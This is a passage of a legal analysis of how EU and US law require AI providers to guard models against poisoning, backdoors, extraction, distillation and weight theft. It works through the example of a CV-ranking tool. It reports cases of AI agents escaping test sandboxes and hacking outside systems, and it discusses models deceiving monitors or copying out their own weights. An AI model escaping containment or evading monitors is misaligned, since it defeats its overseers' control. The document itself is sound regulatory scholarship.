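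Recital 76, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, describes cybersecurity more broadly. In the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it includes resilience against attempts to alter what systems do or "compromise their security properties". It also mentions attacks through "the underlying ICT infrastructure", the ordinary computers and software that a system runs on. Recitals are not binding. The EU's Court of Justice often relies on them to interpret unclear articles, but does not let them override an article's wording.

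Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions, whereas Article 15(4), on robustness, requires "technical and organisational measures". This matters because many security failures are organisational. LiteLLM's October compromise, for example, began with a key that staff had decided to cancel but then forgot about. Much of RAND's advice on protecting model weights is also organisational, such as giving fewer people access. Nolte and colleagues find it unclear whether Article 15(5) requires such measures. Providers would still be unwise to ignore them, because most technical solutions can fail if an organisation is careless.

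### "Resilient" and "as resilient as possible"

In the Act, robustness means coping with unintended errors and faults. Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" in this respect, while Article 15(5), which covers cybersecurity, requires them only to be "resilient". Nolte and colleagues conclude that the standard for cybersecurity is slightly lower, and suggest this is because providers have more control over their own errors than over attackers.

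Article 15 seems to demand more of providers on errors than on attacks. A high-risk system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, whereas it must be "resilient" to attacks, using solutions that are "appropriate" to the risks. Suppose the vendor of a CV-screening tool could make it handle unusual layouts better by running a second, expensive model. The vendor would struggle to argue that this was not "possible", but could more easily refuse to spend the same amount on a defence against an improbable attack. The wording could also support the opposite reading, because "as resilient as possible" excuses a provider from anything impossible, while "resilient" sounds like a result that the provider must achieve. But the requirement for "appropriate" solutions makes it unlikely that a provider would break the law every time an attack succeeded. The practical difference between the two duties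 is probably small, because Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate" level of both robustness and cybersecurity.

It may be hard to tell which standard applies, because the vendor can see the same strange scores whether the cause is an accident or an attack. If a data broker carelessly mislabels some hiring records, the resulting errors are a problem of robustness and data quality, but if a rival bribed someone at the broker to mislabel them, the errors are a cybersecurity problem. The dispute over Qwen showed that even specialists can disagree about whether someone planted a behaviour.

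### Whether the article covers model theft

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that Article 15 concerns how a system behaves when someone tries to interfere with it, and does not aim to prevent theft or copying of the model. The general rule in Article 15(5) supports this reading, because it covers attempts to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, and copying the ranking tool's weight files alters none of these. The thief may misuse the copy, but that does not alter the original tool either, because the copy is a separate system.

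The Act's treatment of the most capable general-purpose models also supports the narrow reading of Article 15. Recital 115, which explains the separate cybersecurity duty for those models, mentions "model theft", so the legislators may have left theft out of Article 15 on purpose.

Casarosa (2024), in *The risk of unreliable standards*, reached a similar conclusion but regarded it as a defect in the law, criticising Article 15 for concentrating on training and failing to account for attacks on deployed systems, such as model extraction. This criticism is overstated, because the article's list of attacks includes inputs designed to cause mistakes, which attackers send to systems already in use.

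The list also includes "confidentiality attacks", which is the main difficulty for the narrow reading. Gardhouse and colleagues quote the term but describe the list as focusing on tampering with data, models or inputs. An attack on confidentiality normally extracts information without tampering with anything. The legislators also chose to add the term during the negotiations, along with model poisoning. The Commission's 2021 proposal had listed only data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws.

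Nolte and colleagues read the article more broadly. They interpret confidentiality attacks as attempts to extract information about the training data or the model, which includes model extraction. They also name the theft of model weights among the threats that Article 15(5) is meant to protect against. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 lends this reading some support because it defines cybersecurity broadly, as protecting network and information systems, their users and other people affected by cyber threats. The AI Act relies on that law in Article 42(2), which presumes that a system with a suitable certificate under the Cybersecurity Act meets the cybersecurity requirements the certificate covers.

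Recital 76 also supports the broad reading. It covers attempts to "compromise" a system's security properties, and confidentiality is a standard security property, so the recital covers theft. One of its examples of an attack is membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Like theft, this doesn't change any output, so the legislators cannot have thought of cybersecurity only as protection from interference.

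However, membership inference harms the person whose record the attacker finds, so it doesn't follow that the article also protects the vendor's investment. "Confidentiality attacks" would still have a meaning if it covered only attacks on personal data. The broad reading is weakest for weight theft. Nolte and colleagues list it as an example without deriving it from the wording, and their abstract describes cybersecurity under the Act as resilience against "performance disruptions", a phrase that fits silent theft poorly.

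The Act's purpose also counts against a duty to protect the vendor's property for its own sake. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the rules as protecting "public interests as regards health safety and fundamental rights". A rival who clones the ranking tool to save money does not obviously harm any of these. Supporters of the broad reading could reply that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property, including intellectual property. But nothing in the Act stops the vendor from publishing its weights, so it would be odd to fine it for failing to guard them.

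Under a middle reading, which avoids most of these problems, Article 15 covers model theft when the copy would help someone harm other people. The wording allows this reading because it lists confidentiality attacks and requires the measures against them to be appropriate to the risks. How much a provider must do then depends on what a thief could do to applicants or the public, not on the model's value to its owner.

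Suppose one vendor sells the simple tool that counts years of experience and spelling mistakes, and a second sells a language model fine-tuned on thousands of past applications. A copy of the simple tool reveals three numbers, and applicants can already guess that experience helps and mistakes hurt, so the first vendor could reasonably do very little about extraction. A thief with the language model could privately test doctored CVs until one got a perfect score. The thief might also recover details of past applicants, because language models sometimes memorise parts of their training data. The second vendor would therefore need real protection against theft even if it didn't care about losing its investment.

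The middle reading also has difficulties. A vendor can't know what a thief will want, so it has to guess which harms are realistic. Guarding the weights also prevents less harm if attackers can develop a hostile CV on an open-weight model instead, which Vassilev and colleagues said is sometimes possible. To fine a vendor over a theft, a regulator would have to explain how the copy endangered someone. Still, this reading is probably the best of the three, because it gives effect to every part of Article 15(5) and fits the Act's purpose. The Commission has to issue guidelines on Article 15 and could adopt one of these readings in them, but only the Court of Justice can settle which reading is correct.

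On any reading, the duty falls on the provider. If the vendor installed the tool on an employer's own servers, the employer, as deployer, would hold a copy of the weights. Mistral's model leaked through a customer's employee in a similar situation. As Gardhouse and colleagues note, deployers have no duty under the Act to protect the model from theft. They only have to take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions, so the vendor would need to put security requirements in those instructions.

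### Poisoned models and compromised packages

A backdoor in the downloaded base model is clearly model poisoning. The Act defines this as manipulating "pre-trained components used in training", and the vendor uses the base model to train its own. If another vendor ran the same base model without fine-tuning it, one could object that the vendor had not used it in training. This would make little practical difference, because a backdoor alters the tool's outputs, so the general rule covers it anyway.

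The provider must take appropriate measures to detect poisoning, but this can't require it to find every backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test could do so, under standard cryptographic assumptions. A provider that tested its model sensibly and still missed a well-hidden backdoor would not necessarily have broken the law.

A compromised package such as LiteLLM is not on the list. It is at most a "system vulnerability", so only the general rule could apply, not the more specific requirements. The general rule covers malware that changes the ranking, because that alters an output, but it may not cover malware that only copies passwords and sends them to an attacker. In that case the ranking tool still works as before, and the provider could argue that the article does not apply until someone uses the passwords to interfere with the tool. Recital 76 weakens that argument,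 because under it providers should take account of the underlying infrastructure "as appropriate".

The Act doesn't explain how to recognise an AI-specific vulnerability. Nolte and colleagues propose a test: imagine replacing the AI model with a non-AI one, such as a set of rules written by human experts. If the vulnerability would disappear, it is AI-specific. Applied to the attacks on the ranking tool, the test gives these results:

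| Attack | Alters use, outputs or performance? | On the list in Article 15(5)? | Would a non-AI model remove the weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctored hiring records | Yes | Yes, as data poisoning | Yes |
| Backdoor in the base model | Yes | Yes, as model poisoning | Yes |
| Instructions hidden in a chat template | Yes | Not by name | Yes |
| Compromised code package | Only if it interferes with the tool | No | No |
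| Model extraction through the API | No | Arguably, as a confidentiality attack | Not always |
| Copying weight files from the server | No | Arguably, as a confidentiality attack | No |

The test works well for most third-party components. Hand-written rules need no training data, base model or chat template, so an attacker would have none of these to poison. But a program that uses such rules can still install a malicious package, and an intruder can copy the rules from its server as easily as a model's weights.

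The test is less helpful for extraction. If an experienced recruiter, rather than a training program, had decided that the simple tool should add 0.4 to the score for each year of experience and subtract 0.6 for each spelling mistake, the same three invented CVs would still reveal those numbers. Under the test, this vulnerability isn't AI-specific, but the Act lists confidentiality attacks as AI-specific. The Act also lists inputs designed to cause mistakes, although hidden keywords in a CV can fool a hand-written filter too. The test is therefore most useful for deciding about attacks that the Act doesn't mention.

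Malicious pickle files are hard to classify even with the test. If the vendor used rules instead of a model, it would have no weights to load, but it might save the rules as a pickle file and face the same danger. The weakness is in a file format that ordinary software also uses, so it is probably better to treat it as a general system vulnerability.

### Controls outside the model

A vendor that cannot make its model secure may still be able to secure the system. The JRC concluded in 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, that a system can comply through measures outside the model if these effectively reduce its cybersecurity risks. For example, the vendor could score every CV with a second, simpler model from a different source. If one model gave a CV 100 and the other gave it 40, the tool would send the CV to a recruiter without a score. This would catch many backdoors even if nobody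 knew the trigger. It would also create more work for recruiters, because the two models would sometimes give honest CVs very different scores.

Nolte and colleagues argue that the provider has to assess each component separately, including each model, and then combine the results. Their main reason is that the list names particular targets, such as training data and pre-trained components. The JRC, by contrast, applies the requirement to the whole system. The two approaches are compatible in most cases. The vendor would have to examine the base model for poisoning, but it could rely on the second model and the recruiters if the examination was inconclusive.

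The JRC also warned that outside controls may not be enough for some high-risk systems that use emerging AI technologies, so those systems might be unable to comply at all. Extraction of a simple model is one risk that is hard to control from outside, because it takes so few queries that any limit low enough to stop a thief would also stop an ordinary recruiter. The broad reading would make it hard to sell such a model lawfully through an API, while the middle reading would let the vendor accept the risk if a copy would not help anyone harm applicants.

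### What suppliers must tell the provider

The vendor did not train the base model or write most of its software, so it needs information from the people who did. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with its suppliers of AI models, tools, services, components and processes. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The vendor could use it to find out where a model's training data came from, how the supplier tested for backdoors, and how quickly the supplier will report a breach.

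In the version on EUR-Lex, the duty in Article 25 does not apply to people who make tools, services, processes or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence. It therefore does not cover the volunteer who maintains the PDF library or the developers of the open-source version of LiteLLM. This exception is reasonable, because volunteers would probably stop publishing their work if every commercial user could demand paperwork. But it means that the vendor cannot rely on Article 25 for many of the packages that attackers are most likely to compromise.

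General-purpose models are outside the exception, even if they are open-weight. The vendor therefore formally needs a written agreement with the maker of the language model it downloaded, though the maker may have thousands of other users it has never heard of. Open licences typically disclaim all responsibility and promise no assistance, so they are unlikely to meet this requirement, even if they are written agreements of a sort. The maker must separately give downstream providers enough information for a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations. Gardhouse and colleagues object that the Act is vague about what this duty requires and gives downstream companies few ways to demand more.

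Article 25 also covers companies that turn someone else's system into a high-risk one. For example, an employer that sets up a general office assistant to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties of Article 15. Under the amended Article 25(2), the assistant's original provider must give the employer technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, where the employer needs them to comply. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not change the assistant into a high-risk system. Most large developers will probably do so.

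The Digital Omnibus made these duties easier to enforce. Breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) can now be fined as heavily as breaches of Article 15, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower). However, Article 25 can only make suppliers share what they know, so a model maker that unknowingly collected 250 poisoned web pages would not know to report the resulting backdoor.

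### The draft cybersecurity standard

The technical detail missing from Article 15(5) will come from a European standard, prEN 18282, which CEN and CENELEC circulated as a draft in May 2026. Under the draft, the provider describes the system's circumstances, identifies AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks are relevant, and then chooses measures. Model poisoning and confidentiality attacks each have their own clause, divided under the Act's five verbs: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. In the model poisoning clause, the heading for "control" adds "impact limitation", which is a sensible aim because nobody can be sure of finding a backdoor. Later clauses cover testing for poisoning and for leaks of confidential information.

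The draft defines a confidentiality attack as one that compromises a system's confidentiality, for instance by extracting sensitive information about its training data, model parameters or "proprietary system behaviour". A note expressly includes model extraction, as Nolte and colleagues do. Distillation without permission would probably qualify too, because it copies the system's behaviour. Another note describes these attacks as exploiting a system's outputs, responses or interfaces, which an intruder who copies weight files from a server doesn't need to do.

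The draft also excludes "conventional cybersecurity", which it defines as cybersecurity that is not specific to AI. DIN describes the project in the same way. Copying files from a badly protected server and compromising a code package are both conventional attacks, so the standard would cover copying a model through its API but probably not stealing the complete weights from a server. The exclusion makes sense because other standards already deal with servers and networks. But a provider that followed only this standard would have no presumption of conformity for the conventional part of its security and would have to demonstrate that part some other way, for instance through the Cyber Resilience Act.

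The draft's introduction refers to harm to safety, health and fundamental rights, which fits the narrow and middle readings of the duty's purpose. But its definition of cybersecurity risk refers to "loss or disruption", and a note adds harm to an organisation, so the vendor's own loss from a stolen model could count as a risk. A standard cannot change the meaning of the Act, though, so a provider would not break the law merely by disagreeing with a definition in the standard.

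The draft leaves providers a lot of discretion. If a technique is not "reasonably attainable", a provider can use another measure and justify the choice in its technical documentation. This fits the JRC's idea of controls outside the model, and the vendor could use it to defend the second scoring model. Providers could also use it as an excuse, since they make the first judgment about what is attainable. The draft covers organisational as well as technical solutions, but the organisational controls in its annex are only recommendations.

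prEN 18282 was still unfinished in December 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* listing shows that the formal consultation (the enquiry) began on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late, and forecasts publication on 12 January 2027. In November, DIN's project page still showed only the May draft. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, also lists the standard as under development.

The final text of prEN 18282 may differ little from the draft. CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure for AI standards that skips the final vote if the enquiry has a positive result and defers comments from the enquiry to the next version. If prEN 18282 follows this procedure, any clearer rule on stolen weights requested in the enquiry could not appear before the second edition.

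After publication, the cybersecurity standard still needs the Commission's review and a citation in the Official Journal. EN 18286, the quality management standard, took three months to go from adoption in July 2026 to citation in October, according to Digital Policy Alert. At that pace, the cybersecurity standard could take effect in April 2027, almost eight months before the rules for hiring tools apply, but another delay as long as the last one would use up that time.

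## Legal duties to protect the weights of the most capable models

It is debatable whether Article 15 requires the vendor of the CV-ranking tool to guard its model against theft. The AI Act is clearer about the most capable general-purpose models, because someone who stole one could endanger people who have never used it. Article 55(1)(d) requires their providers to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and their physical infrastructure. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws covering developers of such models, but these mostly let each company decide how well to protect its weights.

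### "Adequate" protection under Article 55

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. If the ranking tool's base model is in this class, the model's maker has the duty, whether it provides the model by itself or inside a product (Recital 114). The vendor does not take on the duty just by fine-tuning the model on some hiring records.

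Article 55, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, does not define "adequate". The European Commission's *Recital 115* lists dangers for providers to consider, including accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and "model theft", and suggests securing model weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. A recital is not binding, but Article 55 hardly depends on this one to cover theft, because it protects the model itself, whereas Article 15(5) concerns attempts by third parties to alter what a system does. If someone copies the weights, the provider has failed to protect the model, whether the thief was a stranger or an employee.

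It is less clear whether the duty covers unreleased models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. A developer could therefore argue that it owes no duty for a finished model that it is still testing, even though that may be the model a thief most wants. However, Recital 115 calls for protection "along the entire model lifecycle", and Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to address risks from a model's development as well as its use. There is a similar doubt in the Commission's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents hacked outside organisations during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the case raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment.

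### The security goal in the Code of Practice

Most large Western developers rely on a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission and completed it in July 2025. The Commission and the member states have confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose. However, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

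The Code's rules on weights are in Commitment 6 of its *Safety & Security Chapter*. Each company that signs must define a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defences are meant to stop. These must include insiders and "non-state external threats", which the Code defines as groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with substantial existing hacking infrastructure but no prior access to the company. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop roughly the same attackers.

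The definition's €1 million budget is low for an attacker trying to steal a leading model. These models cost far more than that to train, so a criminal group with a buyer could spend several million euros on the theft and still make a profit. The definition also doesn't account for how much AI models now help hackers.

This minimum does not include state hackers, but a company must add "other expected threat actors" based on its models' current and expected capabilities. A leading developer could hardly claim not to expect state hackers, since RAND devoted two of its five levels to them. But the Code does not specify how strong a state attack the defences should withstand, so a company could name states in its goal and still plan only for their less determined attacks.

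### The listed measures

Appendix 4 of the Code pairs each security objective with at least one measure. The following are the most relevant to weight theft:

| Objective | Listed measure |
|---|---|
| Account for every stored copy | A secure register of all devices and locations that hold the parameters |
| Prevent copying to unmanaged devices | Access controls, with an alert if someone makes such a copy |
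| Protect weights in storage and transit | Strong encryption, with the keys in a dedicated security chip |
| Protect weights while the model runs | Confidential computing, "as appropriate" |
| Make it harder to take weights out through an interface | Hardened interfaces, for example with limits on the rate of output |
| Reduce the risk from insiders and hijacked accounts | Fewer people with direct access to the weights |
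| Stop spies from getting a job at the company | Background checks on employees and contractors |
| Stop a model from copying itself | Sandboxes, which isolate the model and any code it runs |

A company may replace a listed measure with one that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the change in its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It must also explain in the report how its defences meet its Security Goal and how far they follow relevant guidance (the Code gives RAND's report as an example).

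The Code adopts many of RAND's ideas but few of its numbers. It requires a company to limit how many people have direct access to the weights but sets no maximum, so a company could in principle comply by cutting that number from 2,000 to 1,500. The numbers the Code does give can be lenient. For example, companies must check who and what is authorised to access the weights at least every six months, but an attacker found and used LiteLLM's forgotten master key in less time than that.

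The Code's unusually broad definition of insider threats covers senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have joined the company, accidental leaks, and AI models, including a model that copies its own weights out of secure storage ("self-exfiltration"). The Code lists a sandbox as the measure against self-exfiltration. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, which shows that a sandbox can fail against a model that is good at hacking. Nothing published about that incident suggests that the agents copied their own weights, but a company that relies on a sandbox alone would be taking a large risk.

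Appendix 4 also requires companies to check their training data for signs of tampering.

### When the duty ends

A company that signs the Code must protect a model until it securely deletes the parameters or they are "publicly available for download". The duty continues after the company starts selling access through an API, because the weights are still on its servers, but ends for an open-weight model on the day of release. The Code does not specify who has to publish the parameters, so the duty would also seem to end if a thief posted them online, though there would be little left to protect by then. The duty would continue if the thief kept the copy private.

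Commitment 6 also exempts any model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. This is sensible because a criminal gains little from stealing a model if a better one is free, so the theft adds little danger to the public, however much it costs the owner. But it also means that a developer's duty to guard its model can end when another company releases a stronger one for download, which could happen within a year.

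The exemption is hard to apply when each model is better than the other at something. Suppose a closed model is worse than an open-weight one at programming but better at designing viruses. The Code does not specify whether "inferior" means inferior on average or in every respect. But companies must interpret its terms in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk, which favours comparing the models on each dangerous capability separately. On that reading, the closed model would still need protection.

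Article 55 itself has no such exemption. A provider that stopped guarding a model because a better one was available would be following the Code, but the Commission could still find that its protection was not "adequate". The provider would have a good argument against that finding, because how much protection is adequate presumably depends on the harm a thief could do.

### Is distillation "model theft"?

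The EU AI Act does not define "model theft", and its text gives some support both to counting distillation through a paid API as theft and to excluding it. If it counts, Article 55 may require developers to prevent such distillation, which they are currently free to tolerate.

The duty arguably covers distillation, because the article protects "the model" and does not mention weights. Commitment 6 covers "unauthorised access" as well as theft, and someone who uses a false identity to get around a ban has no authorisation. Appendix 4 lists limits on the rate of output, which sound like a defence against mass querying. Including distillation would also fit the purpose of the rules, because a distilled copy released without safeguards could endanger the public much as a stolen one could.

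The details of the Code mostly suggest that distillation, which means training a competing model on another model's answers, does not count as exfiltration. The Code recommends limiting output to reduce the risk of "model parameter exfiltration", but a distiller takes no parameters. Its glossary defines exfiltration as access to or transfer of weights or associated assets "from their secure storage", whereas a distiller collects answers that the company sends out. Distillation fits better under monitoring after release. The Code's examples of such monitoring include collecting information about breaches of a model's use restrictions, which distillation usually violates.

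Distillation is therefore probably not model theft in the sense of Recital 115 or the Code. An attack that solves for parameters through the API is a closer fit, because the attacker obtains a small part of the weights, such as the model's last layer.

Providers still cannot ignore distillation completely. Article 55(1)(b) requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks that stem from the use of their models. If a provider had good evidence that distillers were copying its model's skill at hacking or biology and releasing it without safeguards, the Commission could argue that the provider had to respond, whether or not the copying counted as theft. That argument would apply only to dangerous capabilities, so it would not oblige a provider to stop distillers from copying its model's prose style.

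### Signers, non-signers and the AI Office

By August 2025, when Article 55 began to apply, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains Commitment 6. Meta publicly refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

A company that does not sign the Code has the same duty under Article 55. Until there is a harmonised standard for these models, it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Meta, for example, could present its own security plan and explain why the plan protects the weights well enough. Such a company avoids the Code's detailed list but has less certainty about what the Commission will accept.

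The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*, the AI Office can now demand documents (Article 91), evaluate models (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information. The AI Office has also opened a channel for complaints from downstream providers, including complaints about cybersecurity. The vendor of the ranking tool could use this channel if it believed that the maker of its base model was careless with security.

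The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission mainly wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission evidently reads Article 55 as covering both theft by people and a model copying itself. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests (Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, 2026).

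A Commission spokesman warned in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Such powers could force a careless developer to improve its security, but they do little after a theft, because withdrawing a model from the market does not retrieve the stolen copy.

The Commission is not known to have fined anyone under Article 55, and it has few people to check what companies tell it. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the office's safety unit. They expected 5 to 15 companies to have these duties, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's training threshold within a few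 years.

### What the US state laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including securing "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

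"Unreleased" could describe weights that the company has not published or the weights of a model that it has not yet launched. On the second reading, a company could leave even its best-selling model out of this part of the framework once customers could use it through an API. The first reading is more sensible and matches the Code, which protects "unreleased model parameters" until they are publicly available for download. On either reading, a company need not describe how it secures the weights of an open-weight model after publishing them.

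SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about models still in testing, because it defines a frontier model by its training, not its release. It is also clearer about distillation, which a framework does not have to cover because the statute defines a model weight as a "numerical parameter" and distillation transfers no parameters.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it closely resembles SB 53, and the frameworks it requires must also cover the security of unreleased weights. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same date and is broadly similar, but also requires independent audits.

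### When a developer must report a theft

The Code treats weight theft as a reportable event in itself, whereas California and New York require someone to be hurt first:

| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the theft have caused death or injury? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline | 5 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
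| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, for breaching the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Under the Code, a company has to report a "serious cybersecurity breach", including the exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning or reasonably suspecting that its model was involved. This duty probably applies even if the theft has not yet harmed people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment, which are the harms the AI Act uses to define a "serious incident". A company might object that the Act's definitions prevail over the Code's, but this objection is weak because the Code has a separate 15-day deadline for most of those harms. The five-day deadline for exfiltration would have little purpose if a theft had to cause one of them first.

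SB 53 defines a critical safety incident to include unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, "that results in death or bodily injury". Suppose a foreign intelligence service copied a model in March, and someone used the copy in October to attack a hospital, killing patients. The developer would not have to report the theft to California in March, when a warning might have helped. Its 15-day reporting period would begin only after it found out that the October attackers had used its model.

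SB 53 also requires a report when a model uses "deceptive techniques" to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This category does not require an injury. A developer could therefore have to report an incident at once if a model tricked its monitors and copied out its own weights, but not if an employee did the same with a hard drive.

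New York's legislature first passed a broader definition. The June 2025 version of its RAISE Act covered "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of weights if the incident provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The governor signed the bill that December on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amended law follows California's definition.

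### Can companies choose their own level of protection?

A fair criticism of the state laws is that they let companies set their own standard. SB 53 requires a company to describe its security practices but doesn't require any particular practice. A developer could seemingly satisfy the part about weights by publishing a framework that describes passwords and access logs (RAND's SL1).

Legislators have considered stricter wording than SB 53's. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required reasonable protections for the model itself, appropriate to the risks from "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". "Advanced persistent threats" usually means state hackers. The RAISE Act of June 2025 similarly required a written plan with reasonable cybersecurity protections against "sophisticated actors". This wording would have let a court judge whether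 a company's protections were reasonable, whereas SB 53 mainly lets it judge whether the company did what it had promised.

Defenders of the laws can reply that it is useful to make developers' security promises enforceable. Before 2026, a developer could announce strict security and quietly drop it, but a large developer in California now breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. Publishing the frameworks also lets customers, journalists and rival companies compare them, which may shame developers with the weakest ones into improving.

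The strength of this reply depends on how specific the promise is. Anthropic's two-party authorisation is easy to check, because it only requires finding out whether one employee can act alone. Its expectation that limits on outgoing data would "over time" make theft very difficult is nearly impossible to enforce. Companies that can be fined for breaking a promise also have a reason to make vague ones. SB 53 lets companies change their frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a developer that finds a commitment too expensive can usually withdraw it. Companies may also redact details to protect their security. This is reasonable because a full description of the defences would help thieves, but the public may not see the most important promises as a result.

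The penalties are small as well. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is probably less than a serious security improvement would cost. Only California's attorney general can sue to collect that penalty, so the hospital in the example could not use SB 53 to get compensation.

The Illinois audits could make companies' security promises more credible. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. SB 53 only requires a company to describe how it uses outside assessors, and the EU's Code calls for external security reviews "as appropriate" where a company lacks the expertise. An auditor could count the people who can copy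 the weights, or check that the company has found every stored copy, without publishing anything useful to a thief. But an auditor who only checks whether a company follows its own framework would have to pass a company that met very weak commitments.

The objection is weaker against the EU's rules. A company that signs the Code chooses its Security Goal, but the goal has a minimum. The company must also achieve the listed objectives, even if it replaces the measures. Most importantly, the Commission can decide that a company's protection is not "adequate" even if the company kept every promise.

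## Duties to check components and report breaches under general EU cybersecurity law

The list in Article 15(5) of the AI Act does not include compromised code packages such as LiteLLM, and malware that only steals passwords may fall outside the article entirely. Other EU laws cover some of these cases. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products, the NIS2 directive sets them for organisations in important sectors, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data. None of them mentions model weights, so deciding what they require when someone poisons or steals a model takes some interpretation.

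### Installed software and hosted services

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies to "products with digital elements". These are hardware or software products that can connect to a device or network and are supplied on the EU market in the course of business. Most of the CRA's duties fall on the manufacturer, the person or company that markets the product under its own name. If the vendor of the CV-ranking tool gives employers copies to install on their own servers, the tool is a product and the vendor is its manufacturer.

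If the vendor keeps the tool on its own server and sells access through an API, the CRA probably doesn't apply. Under guidance the European Commission adopted in July 2026, a product is in scope only if users receive the software and can operate it on their side, according to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The guidance isn't binding, but another law firm, Jones Day (2026), expects national authorities to refer to it. The March draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), was less clear because it treated both remote access and downloading as ways of making software available.

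The legislators left most hosted services to NIS2, which covers cloud services, including software that customers use over the internet. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), an industry association, relied on this when it asked for the CRA to explicitly exclude general-purpose cloud services. But NIS2 generally covers only medium-sized and larger companies, so a hosted tool from a vendor with 20 employees can fall outside both laws.

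A hosted service does come under the CRA if an installed product needs it. Suppose the vendor also offers recruiters a mobile app that sends CVs to its server and displays the scores. The app is a product and can't provide scores without the server, so the vendor has to secure the scoring service as part of the product. This duty covers only the processing that the app needs, not the vendor's whole network. It wouldn't cover a second copy of the weights on a training computer. It also wouldn't cover a model such as Claude that wrote the candidate summaries, because another company designs and runs it.

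### Checking and listing components

Most of the CRA applies from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for hiring tools start to apply. Products on the market by then have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them later.

The manufacturer must assess the product's cybersecurity risks and design it accordingly. Under Article 13(5), it must also exercise due diligence with third-party components, so that they don't compromise the product's security. Recital 34 suggests checking whether a component carries the CE marking (its maker's declaration that it meets EU rules), gets regular security updates, and has vulnerabilities listed in public databases. It also suggests running further tests.

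Most of these checks would have done little against the malicious versions of LiteLLM. The project issued frequent updates, and no database lists a malicious release in its first few minutes. Only a test of the package itself, such as comparing it with the public source code, might have caught the malware. The CRA lets diligence vary with the risk, so the vendor should check a gateway that holds its API keys much more carefully than a library that draws charts.

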